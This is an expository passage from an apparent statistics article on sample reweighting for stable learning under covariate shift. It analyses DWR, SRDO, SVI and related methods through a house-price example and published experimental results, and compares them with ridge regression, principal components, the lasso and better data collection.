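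E[w²] = (1 − ρ²) / √(1 − 4ρ²).

If |ρ| is 0.5 or more, one eigenvalue of M is zero or negative and the integral is infinite. The table shows how quickly the cost rises before that point:

| Correlation | VIF | E[w²] | Effective size of 10,000 samples | Noise variance along the thin direction, relative to OLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.04 | 1.05 | 9,500 | 1.1 |
| 0.4 | 1.19 | 1.4 | 7,100 | 2.5 |
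| 0.49 | 1.32 | 3.8 | 2,600 | 50 |
| 0.5 or more | 1.33 or more | infinite | – | infinite |

A correlation of 0.5 corresponds to a VIF of only 1.33, well below the levels at which analysts start to worry about collinearity. For normal inputs, exact independence weights therefore have finite variance only when there is little collinearity to remove.

The last column shows that reweighting can increase the noise variance of the slope by more than the drop in effective sample size suggests. At a correlation of 0.49, the effective sample size falls by a factor of about 4, while the noise variance rises by a factor of 50. The largest weights go to samples far out along the thin direction, which already have the most influence on the slope in that direction, so reweighting further amplifies the noise in those few outcomes.

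In any real sample the weights are finite, but they can only emphasise houses in the sample. The weighted variance along the thin direction therefore can't exceed the largest squared position of any house. With 10,000 houses and a correlation of 0.99, the most extreme house is typically about four standard deviations out, at a position of 0.4. This limits the weighted variance to about 0.16, far below the target of 1, and reaching even 0.16 would mean putting nearly all the weight on one house.

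### Less ambitious targets

An analyst might accept a target that is only somewhat less correlated than the training data. Suppose the training inputs are normal with covariance matrix Σ, and the target is normal with the same mean and covariance matrix T. By the same calculation, E[w²] is finite only if 2T⁻¹ − Σ⁻¹ has only positive eigenvalues, so the target's variance must be less than twice the training variance in every direction.

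This applies to the thin direction, so γ_w² is less than 2γ² and γ_w is less than √2γ. The limit δ/γ on the slope error therefore falls by less than 30%. In the house example, the variance along the thin direction must stay below 0.02. If each input keeps its variance of 1, the correlation in the target must stay above 0.98.

Within this range, the cost is modest at first. Stretching the variance along one direction by a factor k, and leaving the others alone, gives

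E[w²] = 1/√(k(2 − k)).

That is 1.15 for a 50% increase in variance and 7.1 for a 99% increase. The figure stays small over the first 50% and becomes prohibitive only near the limit.

### Clipped weights

The infinity comes from the unbounded tails of the normal distribution. If the analyst cuts off both inputs at two standard deviations, every weight is finite. But at a correlation of 0.99, the weight for a house in the empty corner, with a very large area and very few rooms, would still be more than 10¹⁷⁰. Bounding the inputs helps in practice only if the data include these rare combinations.

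Clipping the weights works better. Xu and colleagues restrict each weight to a range such as 1/20 to 20 in their experiments with SRDO. Clipping the exact weights for the house example to this range and then rescaling them to average 1 raises the variance along the thin direction from 0.01 to 0.041 and leaves a correlation of about 0.93. About 11 of 10,000 houses have the maximum weight.

The table compares clipping with the other kinds of weights for houses trained at a correlation of 0.99. The last two columns give root-mean-square errors with unlimited data:

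| Weights | E[w²] | Variance along thin direction | Slope error | Error at correlation 0.99 | Error at correlation 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal (OLS) | 1 | 0.01 | 0.80 | 0.060 | 0.72 |
| Favouring average-sized houses until the correlation is zero | 10 | 0.01 | 0.80 | 0.060 | 0.72 |
| Normal target with 50% more variance along the thin direction | 1.15 | 0.015 | 0.65 | 0.062 | 0.57 |
| Independence weights clipped at 20 | 12.7 | 0.041 | 0.42 | 0.071 | 0.35 |
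| Exact independence weights | infinite | 1 | 0.08 | 0.094 | 0.060 |

Clipping halves the error in the uncorrelated town and reduces accuracy only slightly in the original one. It avoids the √2 limit because the clipped target isn't normal. But the inputs remain strongly correlated, so Theorem 5.1 doesn't apply, and an unstable variable could retain part of its coefficient. Clipping also reduces 10,000 houses to an effective sample of about 790.

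### Correlations that may not need removing

Yu, Cui and colleagues (2022) consider complete independence almost impossible to achieve with a finite sample in *Stable Learning via Sparse Variable Independence*. DWR can't bring its loss close to zero unless the sample is much larger than the number of inputs, and SRDO's random resampling only roughly approximates its target distribution. As a result, unstable variables can keep coefficients well away from zero.

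They also object to removing correlations among the stable variables. These correlations are often strong, so removing them greatly reduces the effective sample size, and it does not help separate S from V. Several later algorithms try to limit this loss, for instance by decorrelating only some of the inputs.

In the house example, floor area and number of rooms are both stable variables, and the whole benefit of reweighting comes from removing the correlation between them. The objection holds if that correlation will persist wherever the analyst uses the model, because removing it then only adds noise and makes the predictions slightly worse. The analyst can also leave the correlation in place when fitting a model flexible enough to capture the premium for large rooms, provided the data contain enough unusual houses to learn it from. But a linear model that leaves out the premium will fail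 in a town where area and rooms are related differently, even if none of its inputs are unstable.

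## What experiments on regression and tabular data show

Shen and colleagues and Kuang and colleagues tested their methods on simulated data with known coefficients and on a few real datasets. In both papers, reweighting helped most when the test data differed strongly from the training data. It helped little or did harm when the training and test data were similar or the sample was small. Later papers confirmed the problem with small samples and proposed several fixes.

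### SRDO on five correlated pairs

Shen and colleagues simulated ten normally distributed inputs in five pairs, with the same correlation within every pair. They trained each model at one correlation and tested it at others. The table compares OLS with SRDO, which uses a classifier's odds to weight the training data towards independent inputs. The mean error is the root-mean-square prediction error averaged over the test environments, and the spread is its standard deviation across them.

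| Training correlation | Samples | Coefficient error, OLS | Coefficient error, SRDO | Mean error (spread), OLS | Mean error (spread), SRDO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,000 | 1.528 | 1.402 | 1.173 (0.047) | 1.141 (0.027) |
| 0.7 | 1,000 | 1.896 | 1.759 | 1.261 (0.101) | 1.130 (0.023) |
| 0.9 | 1,000 | 2.964 | 2.544 | 1.476 (0.213) | 1.225 (0.065) |
| 0.9 | 500 | 3.241 | 3.421 | 1.382 (0.153) | 1.385 (0.126) |
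| 0.9 | 2,000 | 3.184 | 2.810 | 1.613 (0.263) | 1.384 (0.150) |
| 0.9 | 10,000 | 3.168 | 2.762 | 1.574 (0.243) | 1.269 (0.093) |

Noise alone produces an error of 1. With a correlation of 0.9 and 1,000 samples, SRDO removed about half of the error above that level and reduced the spread by about 70%. With 500 samples, its coefficients were worse than OLS's, and its predictions were no better on average. Shen and colleagues attribute this to the extra variance from reweighting.

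Four penalised regressions, two of them designed for correlated inputs, each had a mean error within about 1% of that of OLS. This was a hard test, because three of the four work best when many true coefficients are zero, and here none were.

The prediction results may overstate how well SRDO predicts. Shen and colleagues calculated them from the most accurate fit in training, then repeated the procedure 30 times. An analyst with one real sample can't choose among fits by their distance from the truth. Choosing the most accurate fit also hides some of the variance that uneven weights cause, which may be why SRDO matched OLS on prediction with 500 samples even though its coefficients were worse.

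### A problem with the printed formula

Shen and colleagues print the omitted term for this simulation as b(X) = Xv, where v is the unit vector along the direction in which the inputs vary least. This term is linear in the inputs, so OLS absorbs all of it into its coefficients. With unlimited data, every weighting that depends only on the inputs gives the same coefficients as OLS, β̄ + v. With limited data, uneven weights only add noise around them. Reweighting therefore could not reduce the average coefficient error, yet with 10,000 samples the reported error is 2.76 for SRDO and 3.17 for OLS. The bound δ/γ can't explain the difference, because it concerns a bias that depends on the weights, and here all weights give the same bias.

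The OLS results don't fit the formula either. All five pairs have the same correlation, so five directions tie for the smallest variance, and v is a random mixture of them in each sample. The absolute values of v's entries add up to about 2.65 on average, whatever the correlation. With 1,000 samples, OLS should therefore have a coefficient error of roughly 2.7 in every row, but the reported errors rise from 1.53 at a correlation of 0.5 to 2.96 at 0.9.

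The simulation probably used a different term from the printed one. If that term was nonlinear, reweighting could have helped for the reason Shen and colleagues give. Rescaling v alone would not have made reweighting help. The simulation is so far only weak evidence for the proposed mechanism, although it may still fairly record how SRDO performed.

### Creating environments by selection

Kuang and colleagues used a simulation that matches their theory more clearly. Half of the inputs were stable and half unstable, and the outcome was

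Y = Sβ_S + S₁S₂S₃ + ε.

The linear models left out the product S₁S₂S₃. To create a spurious correlation, Kuang and colleagues generated many samples and kept each one with a probability that depended on one of the unstable variables, V:

probability of keeping = |r|^(−5D), with D = |f(S) − V| if r is positive and D = |f(S) + V| if r is negative.

Here f(S) is the expected outcome, and r is the bias rate. At r = 1.7, a sample in which V differs from f(S) by 0.1 has a 77% chance of staying in the data, while one with a difference of 1 has a 7% chance. The V values that remain are therefore close to the expected outcome, or to its negative when r = −1.7. With more inputs, the same rule applies to a tenth of them, and a sample's chance of staying is the product of the probabilities for those inputs.

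The selection rule does not depend on the noise ε, so the expected outcome for any given inputs stays the same. Each value of r gives a new environment under covariate shift. Because V resembles all of f(S), including the product that the linear model omits, it is also a good proxy for that product.

With 2,000 samples, ten inputs and a training bias rate of 1.7, OLS had a total error of 0.332 on the coefficients of the unstable variables. DWR, which weights the samples to make the covariances between inputs small, had an error of 0.077. The spread of the prediction error across environments was 0.090 for OLS and 0.012 for DWR. More data did not reduce OLS's error on these coefficients, which was 0.331 with 1,000 samples and 0.338 with 4,000.

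The mean prediction error improved much less, from 0.514 to 0.473. Kuang and colleagues tested on bias rates of both signs. DWR did worse than OLS when the test bias rate was above 1.3, because V was then still a useful proxy, and much better than OLS when the rate was below −1.3. The average gain therefore depends on how many test environments reverse the correlation, which the experimenter decides.

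DWR's advantage in estimating V's coefficients shrank as the number of inputs grew, but its advantage in prediction did not. These results are for 2,000 samples and a training bias rate of 1.5:

| Inputs | Error on V's coefficients, OLS | Error on V's coefficients, DWR | Mean error (spread), OLS | Mean error (spread), DWR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.243 | 0.052 | 0.486 (0.058) | 0.476 (0.010) |
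| 20 | 0.426 | 0.260 | 0.523 (0.116) | 0.480 (0.014) |
| 40 | 0.661 | 0.606 | 0.532 (0.138) | 0.490 (0.073) |

DWR has to shrink 45 covariances with ten inputs and 780 with 40, using the same 2,000 weights. Even so, it lowered the mean prediction error more with 40 inputs (by 0.042) than with ten (by 0.010). The coefficient error with 40 inputs is summed over 20 unstable variables, but selection affects only four of them, so the total may understate the improvement on those four.

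This experiment is better evidence about spurious correlation than about strong collinearity. In the version these numbers come from, neighbouring stable variables have a correlation of only about 0.24 before selection, and the stable variables are initially independent of the unstable ones.

### Houses, advertisements and air pollution

Shen and colleagues trained every model to predict the prices of King County houses built between 1900 and 1919, and tested it on houses from all six construction periods. SRDO had the lowest average error and OLS the highest. SRDO was about as accurate as the other methods in the first two periods and much more accurate in the last four.

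Every method had larger errors on newer houses, which Shen and colleagues attribute to a growing shift in the inputs and their correlations. But the 16 inputs include the year of construction. If construction dates are spread evenly within the training period, a house built in 2010 is about 17 training standard deviations from the average year. Even a small error in the coefficient for the year would then produce a large prediction error, whether or not any correlation had changed. SRDO may have performed best partly because it estimated that coefficient more accurately. Buyers may also value the same features differently in old and new houses, in which case the shift isn't covariate shift.

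Their other real dataset came from WeChat, a Chinese messaging app, and recorded whether users liked or disliked advertisements in September 2015. The inputs were 56 user characteristics, such as gender, number of friends and type of phone. Shen and colleagues trained logistic regressions on users in their twenties and tested them on five age groups. They scored each model by the probability that it ranked a random "like" above a random "dislike". SRDO generally helped in the age groups that differed most from the training group, but the gains were moderate. They suggest that these inputs were less collinear than those in the housing data.

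Kuang and colleagues predicted PM₁₀, a measure of particles in the air, from temperature, humidity, pressure, and wind speed and direction. They trained on one US state and tested on ten, including that one. DWR did worse than the penalised regressions in states with weather like the training state's, and better in states where the weather differed more. Its errors varied the least overall.

DWR's gains in distant states agree with the simulation by Kuang and colleagues, but they don't show that changed correlations caused the difference. Kuang and colleagues measured the distance between two states by summing the differences in each input's average, which ignores correlations. The inputs also left out traffic, industry and wildfires, which affect air pollution, so the assumption that the data contain every stable variable probably fails here. The gains suggest that DWR can help even when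 that assumption fails.

### Small samples with collinear stable variables

DWR and SRDO can do worse than OLS when the stable variables are strongly correlated with each other. Yu and colleagues showed this in their paper on sparse variable independence (SVI), where they reused the selection rule of Kuang and colleagues but gave the stable variables correlations of 0.9. With 1,000 samples and a bias rate of 2.5, the mean error was 0.435 for OLS, 0.586 for DWR and 0.601 for SRDO. With 2,000 samples, the three methods had about the same error.

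At a correlation of 0.9, the weights that would make normal inputs exactly independent have infinite variance, so neither method could attain them. Yu and colleagues found that DWR's effective sample size could fall to about a tenth of the actual sample size when the sample was small. At that ratio, a weighted estimate from 1,000 samples would be about as precise as an unweighted one from 100.

With 1,000 samples, the spread in error across environments was 0.043 for DWR and 0.084 for OLS, so DWR's predictions were steadier. But DWR's error in its worst environment was 0.676, compared with 0.572 for OLS, and its average error was also higher. Judging the two methods by spread alone would therefore have been misleading.

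Researchers have tried to lessen this drawback by removing fewer correlations. According to Yu and colleagues' paper on weight averaging, a second 2020 paper led by Shen presents a method that divides the inputs into groups and removes correlations only between groups. The grouping requires training data with environment labels, which SRDO and DWR do not need.

### Using the weights to choose inputs

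SVI needs no environment labels. It alternates between learning weights and estimating which inputs are stable:

1. Learn DWR weights for the training samples.
2. Fit a model to the weighted data in which each input passes through a gate, a random multiplier between 0 and 1, and penalise the expected number of open gates. The fitted setting μⱼ of a gate serves as an estimate of the probability that input j is stable.
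3. Multiply the covariance of inputs j and k in DWR's loss by 1 − μⱼμₖ, so that two inputs that are both probably stable may remain correlated.
4. Repeat these steps, keep the inputs whose μⱼ exceeds a threshold, and fit OLS to them without weights.

If two inputs each have a μ of 0.9, for example, the multiplier is 0.19, and DWR makes little effort to decorrelate them. The table gives results from Yu and colleagues for the simulation with collinear stable variables:

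| Method | Mean error, 1,000 samples | Worst error, 1,000 samples | Mean error, 2,000 samples | Worst error, 2,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLS | 0.435 | 0.572 | 0.428 | 0.554 |
| Gates without weights | 0.498 | 0.694 | 0.471 | 0.635 |
| DWR | 0.586 | 0.676 | 0.421 | 0.475 |
| SRDO | 0.601 | 0.698 | 0.433 | 0.499 |
| SVI, one round | 0.374 | 0.413 | 0.380 | 0.445 |
| SVI, full | 0.356 | 0.415 | 0.357 | 0.380 |

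One round of SVI uses the same kind of weights as DWR, but only to choose inputs. That change alone reduced the error from 0.586 to 0.374 with 1,000 samples, and further rounds helped little. Choosing inputs with gates but no weights did worse than OLS. The weights thus seem more useful for deciding which inputs to drop than for estimating the coefficients of those that remain.

This solution doesn't help when collinearity among stable variables causes the error. In the example of floor area and number of rooms, both inputs are stable, so a successful run of SVI would keep both and return the OLS coefficients of 1.06 and −0.06. These coefficients give an error of $72,000 in the town where the inputs are uncorrelated.

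Yu and colleagues support SVI with a theorem about the lasso, a form of regression that penalises the absolute size of the coefficients. The theorem states that the lasso picks exactly the stable variables, with a probability that approaches 1 as the sample grows, if each unstable variable satisfies

|Cov(V, S) Cov(S)⁻¹ sign(β_S)| < 1

with some margin. To check this condition, one regresses V on the stable variables, gives each coefficient the sign of that variable's effect on the outcome, and adds them up. The absolute total must be less than 1. Some correlation between S and V is therefore acceptable, and the weights need not achieve full independence.

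However, the proof also needs V to be uncorrelated with the omitted term g(S). If both S and V are uncorrelated with g(S), OLS with unlimited data gives V a coefficient of zero anyway. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the case that motivates SVI, in which V acts as a proxy for g(S), and the support for it in that case is experimental.

On the real King County data, SVI had the lowest error in four of the five later construction periods. Yu and colleagues also predicted whether people earn more than $50,000 a year, training on white women and testing on the nine other combinations of race and sex. The methods hardly differed on the four other groups of women. All the methods did worse on the five groups of men, but SVI lost the least accuracy. Part of the loss may occur because the inputs relate to income differently for men, since a man and a woman with the same education and occupation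 may have different chances of earning that much. Reweighting the training data cannot correct for this, because the data includes only women.

### Random weights as artificial environments

He, Shen and colleagues, in *Covariate-Shift Generalization via Random Sample Weighting* (2023), draw many random weighting functions instead of searching for weights that decorrelate the inputs. They treat each weighted version of the training data as a separate environment and add a penalty, similar to that of invariant risk minimisation, if the model's coefficients are far from the best ones in any of these environments. The algorithm draws new weighting functions at each training step so that it doesn't depend on a few unlucky draws.

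This works if the coefficients of unstable variables vary more between weightings than those of stable variables. He and colleagues prove that they do under two assumptions, for one variable of each kind. The weightings must leave the variances and the correlation of S and V unchanged, and V's covariance with the omitted term g must vary more than S's. For standardised inputs with correlation ρ, the first assumption implies

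Var(β_V) − Var(β_S) = (Var(E_w[Vg]) − Var(E_w[Sg])) / (1 − ρ²),

where E_w is the average in the weighted data and the variances are taken over weightings. The two sides always have the same sign, so the second assumption is equivalent to the conclusion. The theorem mainly restates what has to be true of the data for the method to work.

Their simulation is a harder test of collinearity between S and V than the one with independent variables. Each unstable variable mostly copies one stable variable, with a correlation of about 0.9 before selection. The outcome includes a term from a small neural network that a linear model omits, and the scale of the network's random weights controls the size of that term. The table shows the mean squared error over ten test environments. "Clusters" means grouping training samples with similar inputs into environments, then applying an invariance penalty.

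| Setting | OLS | DWR | SRDO | Clusters | Random weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 inputs, bias rate 2, scale 6 | 0.577 | 0.517 | 0.594 | 0.491 | 0.423 |
| 10 inputs, bias rate 3, scale 6 | 0.712 | 0.637 | 0.704 | 0.491 | 0.467 |
| 10 inputs, bias rate 2, scale 7 | 0.718 | 0.685 | 0.705 | 0.442 | 0.385 |
| 10 inputs, bias rate 2, scale 8 | 0.775 | 0.636 | 0.770 | 0.525 | 0.534 |
| 20 inputs, scale 6 | 0.546 | 0.591 | 0.547 | 0.516 | 0.500 |
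| 30 inputs, scale 6 | 0.588 | 0.557 | 0.588 | 0.438 | 0.416 |

SRDO stayed within about 3% of OLS in every setting. DWR improved on OLS by 5% to 18% in five of the six settings but did worse with 20 inputs. Random weighting did much better in most settings, but simple clusters gave much of the same benefit and were slightly better at scale 8. Much of the gain therefore comes from the invariance penalty, and less from the random weights.

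### Averaging several sets of weights

Yu and colleagues propose a fix that can be added to the others. They run the same weight-learning algorithm ten times from different random starting points, average each sample's ten weights, and fit the model with the averages. The runs are independent, so a computer can do them at the same time.

Averaging doesn't spoil the decorrelation. For the version of DWR that also sets the weighted means to zero, the average of any two exact solutions is itself an exact solution. It can also make the weights more even. If ten sets of weights each reduced 1,000 samples to an effective 100, and their deviations from 1 were uncorrelated, the averaged weights would have an effective sample size of about 530. Real runs fall short of this because they share the same training data. For K runs, the expected squared error of the averaged weights is

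bias² + variance/K + (K − 1)/K × covariance between runs.

More runs shrink only the middle term. In the experiments of Yu and colleagues, going beyond ten brought almost no further improvement.

The table shows mean prediction errors from the simulations, with the error after averaging to the right of each arrow. The columns give the number of samples and the correlation within the stable variables S, or within S and within the unstable variables V. The bias rate is 2.1 in the first two columns of results and 2.5 in the others.

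| Method | S at 0.9, 1,000 | S at 0.9, 15,000 | S and V at 0.7, 1,000 | S and V at 0.7, 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLS | 0.393 | 0.382 | 0.602 | 0.602 |
| DWR | 0.600 → 0.507 | 0.391 → 0.375 | 0.861 → 0.853 | 0.682 → 0.563 |
| SRDO | 0.405 → 0.392 | 0.428 → 0.418 | 0.488 → 0.465 | 0.496 → 0.488 |
| SVI | 0.376 → 0.359 | 0.409 → 0.340 | 0.706 → 0.653 | 0.458 → 0.439 |

Averaging reduced every method's error in every column, but often not enough to match OLS. With 1,000 samples and highly correlated stable variables, it lowered DWR's error from 0.600 to 0.507, still well above OLS's 0.393. Without averaging, DWR had a higher mean error than OLS in all four columns. But its worst error in the last column was lower, 0.772 against 0.877, so an analyst who mainly wanted to avoid very bad predictions might have preferred DWR.

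SRDO clearly beat OLS when the stable and unstable variables each had correlations of 0.7. When the stable variables had correlations of 0.9, SRDO still did worse than OLS even with 15,000 samples, so a larger sample doesn't always solve the problem. SVI failed with 1,000 samples when the unstable variables were also collinear, but Yu and colleagues note that this case violates its assumptions.

Part of DWR's gain from averaging may come from how the algorithm starts. Yu and colleagues start it with random weights instead of the equal weights used in the original version. If they also did this when running DWR without averaging, the random start may have made the resulting weights more uneven than necessary.

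Averaging mattered more in a nonlinear simulation. A neural network with 100 hidden units generated the outcome, and the fitted network had ten. With 15,000 samples and a bias rate of 2, the mean error was 0.221 for ordinary training, 0.244 for SRDO, and 0.163 for SRDO with averaging. The nonlinear version of SVI, which uses SRDO weights to choose the inputs, had an error of 0.130 without averaging and 0.126 with it.

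Yu and colleagues also used US census data for five prediction tasks, including employment, health coverage and travel time. They trained models on data from either Alabama or South Carolina and tested them on the other 49 states. Averaging improved each reweighting method on every task.

### Tuning and independence

All of these methods have settings that an analyst must choose, such as how strongly to decorrelate the inputs or how far to penalise uneven weights. For SVI and weight averaging, the researchers chose these settings using held-out data from the training environment, which is realistic because an analyst with a single dataset could do the same. But models that rely on the training correlations score better on such data, so this approach may select settings that decorrelate too little. DWR might have done better with other settings, but an analyst could not have found them from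 the training data.

In the air pollution test, Kuang and colleagues chose DWR's settings using the first four states and then reported results for all ten, which made the task easier for DWR. Three of those four states were not used to fit the coefficients, but they had influenced the settings, so only the other six test DWR on entirely unseen data.

The papers are also not independent of each other, since Peng Cui of Tsinghua University is an author of all five and of the theoretical analysis by Xu and colleagues. The later papers use the same selection rule or a close variant, in which an unstable variable matches the true expected outcome and then reverses. Real correlations may not change so neatly. But the failures of DWR and SRDO are more credible because they come from a group that helped to develop them, even though the group had an interest in showing, in each later paper, a problem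 that its new method solves.

Some of the repeated results are not new evidence. In the nonlinear simulation with a bias rate of 2, the 2025 errors for ordinary training, SRDO and SVI match those in the earlier SVI paper to three decimals at every sample size. The 2025 tables also contain at least one mistake, because SVI with averaging has a worst error of 0.353, which is lower than its mean error of 0.376 in the same setting. Elsewhere, Yu and colleagues list the nonlinear version of SVI with averaging twice for 25,000 samples and a bias rate of 2, with errors of 0.109 and 0.121. The error without averaging is 0.126, so averaging reduces it by either 13% or 4%.

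## Other ways to limit the damage

Instead of reweighting the training data, an analyst can penalise large coefficients, drop inputs, choose a better model form or collect different data. Penalising coefficients and dropping inputs both change the coefficient along the direction in which the training inputs vary little, so how well they work depends on the size of the true effect in that direction.

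### Ridge regression

Ridge regression minimises the average squared error plus λ times the sum of the squared coefficients. With unlimited data its solution is

β = (Σ + λI)⁻¹(Σβ̄ + c),

where I is the identity matrix, Σ is the covariance matrix of the inputs and c lists their covariances with b(x). The penalty therefore adds λ to the variance in every direction. Along a direction with variance v, let θ be the true coefficient and e the OLS error. Since the covariance with b(x) along that direction is v × e, the ridge error is

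(v × e − λ × θ) / (v + λ).

This is a weighted average of e and −θ, with weights proportional to v and λ. Ridge therefore replaces part of the OLS error e with an error from shrinking the true effect θ. In a wide direction, v is much larger than λ, so the error changes little. In a thin direction, v is so small that even a small λ puts most of the weight on −θ.

In the house example, v is 0.01 and e is 0.80. The stable coefficients so far were 0.5 for area and 0.5 for rooms, which makes θ zero. If buyers instead pay only for area, the coefficients are (1, 0) and θ is 1/√2, or 0.71. With λ = 0.1 the error is

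(0.01 × 0.80 − 0.1 × 0.71) / 0.11 = −0.57.

OLS overstates the coefficient along the thin direction by 0.80, and ridge understates it by 0.57. The table gives the error for three possible sets of true coefficients:

| λ | (0.5, 0.5) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (OLS) | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.75 |
| 0.1 | 0.07 | −0.57 | 0.72 |
| 1 | 0.01 | −0.69 | 0.71 |

Ridge reduces the error along the thin direction at every λ if θ is smaller than e in absolute value. If θ is larger and has the same sign as e, a small penalty still reduces the error but a large one increases it. If θ is larger and has the opposite sign, any penalty increases the error. Ridge is therefore the better choice when the correlated inputs have similar effects, because the true coefficient along the thin direction is then close to zero. It hardly helps when only the number of rooms matters.

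Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018), in *Anchor regression*, describe a shift for which ridge is exactly right. Suppose the new data contain the same kinds of houses, but each input has an added independent measurement error of variance λ. The expected squared error in the new data is then the training error plus λ times the sum of the squared coefficients, which is what ridge minimises. With λ = 0.1, such errors lower the measured correlation from 0.99 to 0.90. Ridge is therefore the right remedy when correlations fall because of measurement error, but it isn't designed for a town where builders combine area and rooms differently.

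### Choosing the penalty

λ must equal γ², which is 0.01 here, to halve the OLS error along the thin direction when θ is zero. The usual ways of choosing λ won't find that value in a large sample. *Uniform Consistency of Generalized Cross-Validation for Ridge Regression* (2026) proves that generalised cross-validation, a shortcut for leaving out one sample at a time, selects the penalty with the smallest prediction risk even when the linear model is misspecified. But with two inputs and unlimited training data, that penalty is zero, because OLS by definition minimises error on the training distribution.

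Theory that takes the shift into account can give much the same answer. Patil, Du and Tibshirani (2024), in *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction*, study a case where the true coefficients are random and equally spread over all directions. The best penalty is then

λ = pσ² / (nα²),

where α² is the expected squared length of the coefficient vector. The covariance of the test inputs does not appear in the formula, so an analyst could tune the penalty on training data without knowing the new environment. For 10,000 houses with σ = 1 and coefficients of length 1, λ is 0.0002. This lowers the error along the thin direction only from 0.80 to 0.77 when the coefficients are (1, 0). The formula balances shrinkage against noise and takes no account of the bias from b(x).

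Patil and colleagues also use "covariate shift" in a narrower sense than usual, assuming that the best linear coefficients are the same in training and test. In the house example, the best coefficient along the thin direction changes from θ + 0.80 in the original town to θ + 0.08 in the uncorrelated one. Patil and colleagues would call this a joint shift, because the covariance and the best coefficients both change.

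Patil and colleagues prove that, for fixed coefficients under their version of covariate shift, the best penalty is never negative if there are more samples than inputs. It can be negative if there are more inputs than samples. A negative penalty stretches coefficients instead of shrinking them. If the best coefficients change between training and test, the best penalty can be negative even with plenty of samples. Suppose θ were −2 in the house example. OLS would estimate −1.2 and the best value for the uncorrelated town would be −1.9, so the analyst would need a penalty of about −0.004. In an experiment where ridge predicted the value of a handwritten digit from its image, the best penalty fell from 1.03 without a shift to −0.48 when they left three digits out of the test data. They do not propose a way to find the best penalty from data when the coefficients favour some directions.

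Ridge also uses the same λ for every direction. Timmermans and Alvarez (2026), in *Optimal ridge regularization revisited*, show that when the linear model is correct and there is no shift, the best λ is the noise variance times a factor that depends on how the true coefficients line up with the directions of high and low variance. *Beyond weak convergence of signed spectral measures* (2026) compares ridge with every other continuous rule for shrinking each direction according to its variance. No λ lets ridge match the best of these rules unless the average squared true coefficient is the same at every nonzero level of variance.

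### Principal components, the lasso and dropped inputs

Principal-component regression fits the outcome using only the directions in which the inputs vary most, and sets the coefficients along the others to zero. Its coefficient error along the thin direction is therefore exactly −θ, where θ is the true coefficient, so the method works well only if the outcome does not depend on that direction.

*Benign Overfitting in Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Linear Models* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compares principal-component regression with ridge regression when the linear model is correct and noise is the only problem. In its example, a few directions in the training data have variance 1 and about √n others have variance of order 1/√n, where n is the number of training examples. In the test data, every direction has variance 1. The extra squared error of ridge is then at least of order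 1/√n for any penalty, because a penalty large enough to suppress the noise in all the low-variance directions also shrinks real effects in the high-variance ones. Principal-component regression has extra error of order 1/n, assuming the true coefficients are zero in all the low-variance directions.

When two inputs are correlated, analysts often drop the one less correlated with the outcome. A small misspecification error can make them drop the wrong one. Suppose the coefficients are (0, 1), so only rooms have a linear effect. Without b(x), the covariance with price would be 1 for rooms and 0.99 for area. The premium for large rooms raises the covariance for area by 0.006 and lowers it for rooms by the same amount. Area then has the higher covariance, 0.996 against 0.994, so the analyst drops rooms.

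The lasso, which penalises the absolute values of the coefficients, has the same weakness. With a large penalty, it also keeps only area. With a smaller one, it keeps both inputs, but the error along the thin direction is still 0.80. Moving weight from one positive coefficient to the other leaves the sum of their absolute values unchanged, so the penalty doesn't act on their difference. The elastic net adds a ridge penalty to the lasso's, which pulls the two coefficients towards each other. This again helps only if their true values are similar.

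The table shows root-mean-square errors in the town with uncorrelated inputs, for models fitted with unlimited data at a correlation of 0.99:

| Method | True coefficients (0.5, 0.5) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLS | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Ridge, λ = 0.1 | 0.07 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Widest principal component | 0.10 | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| Area only | 0.63 | 0.10 | 1.33 |

The correlation rule keeps area in all three columns. That is the best choice in the middle column, but it gives nearly twice the error of OLS in the last. An analyst who knows from other evidence which input matters can do better than any of these methods by keeping that input.

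### A richer model

All of these methods leave the misspecification error in place and are meant to limit its effect on the coefficients. An analyst can instead reduce δ by adding the missing term. If the house model had a third input equal to +1 for houses with larger rooms than usual and −1 for the others, δ would be zero. OLS with unlimited data would then return the stable coefficients at any correlation below 1.

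*Computational Efficiency under Covariate Shift in Kernel Ridge Regression* (2025) points out that the true regression function stays the same under covariate shift, so a model that can represent it has the same target in training and test. Tang and colleagues cite Shimodaira's 2000 result that, for a correctly specified model, ordinary unweighted fitting is asymptotically the best of all weighted likelihood methods, since weights then only add noise.

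Adding the wrong term can be far worse than adding none. Suppose the analyst notices some curvature along the thin direction and adds a cubic term in that direction. The training error falls from 0.060 to 0.051, and the new model looks better when validated on similar houses. In the uncorrelated town, its error is about 51, or $5 million, compared with $72,000 for OLS. A typical house there is ten times as far out along the thin direction as a typical training house, so the cubic term is a thousand times as large. A model whose predictions level off outside the training data would do well in this case, but only because the true premium happens to be constant.

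Before adding a term, the analyst needs either data on the input combinations the model will later be used on or a good reason to trust the model's form.

### Collecting data in which the inputs vary separately

New data with weaker correlations raise γ directly. Suppose the analyst replaces some of 10,000 training houses with houses from the uncorrelated town and fits OLS without weights:

| Replaced houses | Variance along thin direction | Slope error |
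|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.80 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 0.44 |
| 1,000 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| 5,000 | 0.51 | 0.09 |

Adding a hundred new houses reduces the error about as much as the clipped independence weights did. The weights greatly reduced the effective sample size, but the new houses make the estimate less noisy because they add variation along the thin direction.

The analyst may not need data from another town if inputs are cheap to observe and outcomes are expensive. For example, the analyst might have a register of the area and number of rooms of a million houses, and a budget to find out 10,000 prices. Picking the houses whose rooms are most unusually large or small reduces the slope error to 0.34 and the standard error along the thin direction from 0.10 to 0.03. Choosing houses by their inputs alone does not change the expected price for given inputs, so it introduces no new bias.

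In an experiment, the researcher sets the inputs. Kiefer and Wolfowitz's designs, which place observations at the corners of the input range, protect best against noise but can be a poor choice when the model has the wrong form. Box and Draper (1959), in *A Basis for the Selection of a Response Surface Design*, divided the average squared error over a region of interest into variance from noise and bias from omitted terms. They found that when both matter, the best design is usually close to the one that minimises bias alone.

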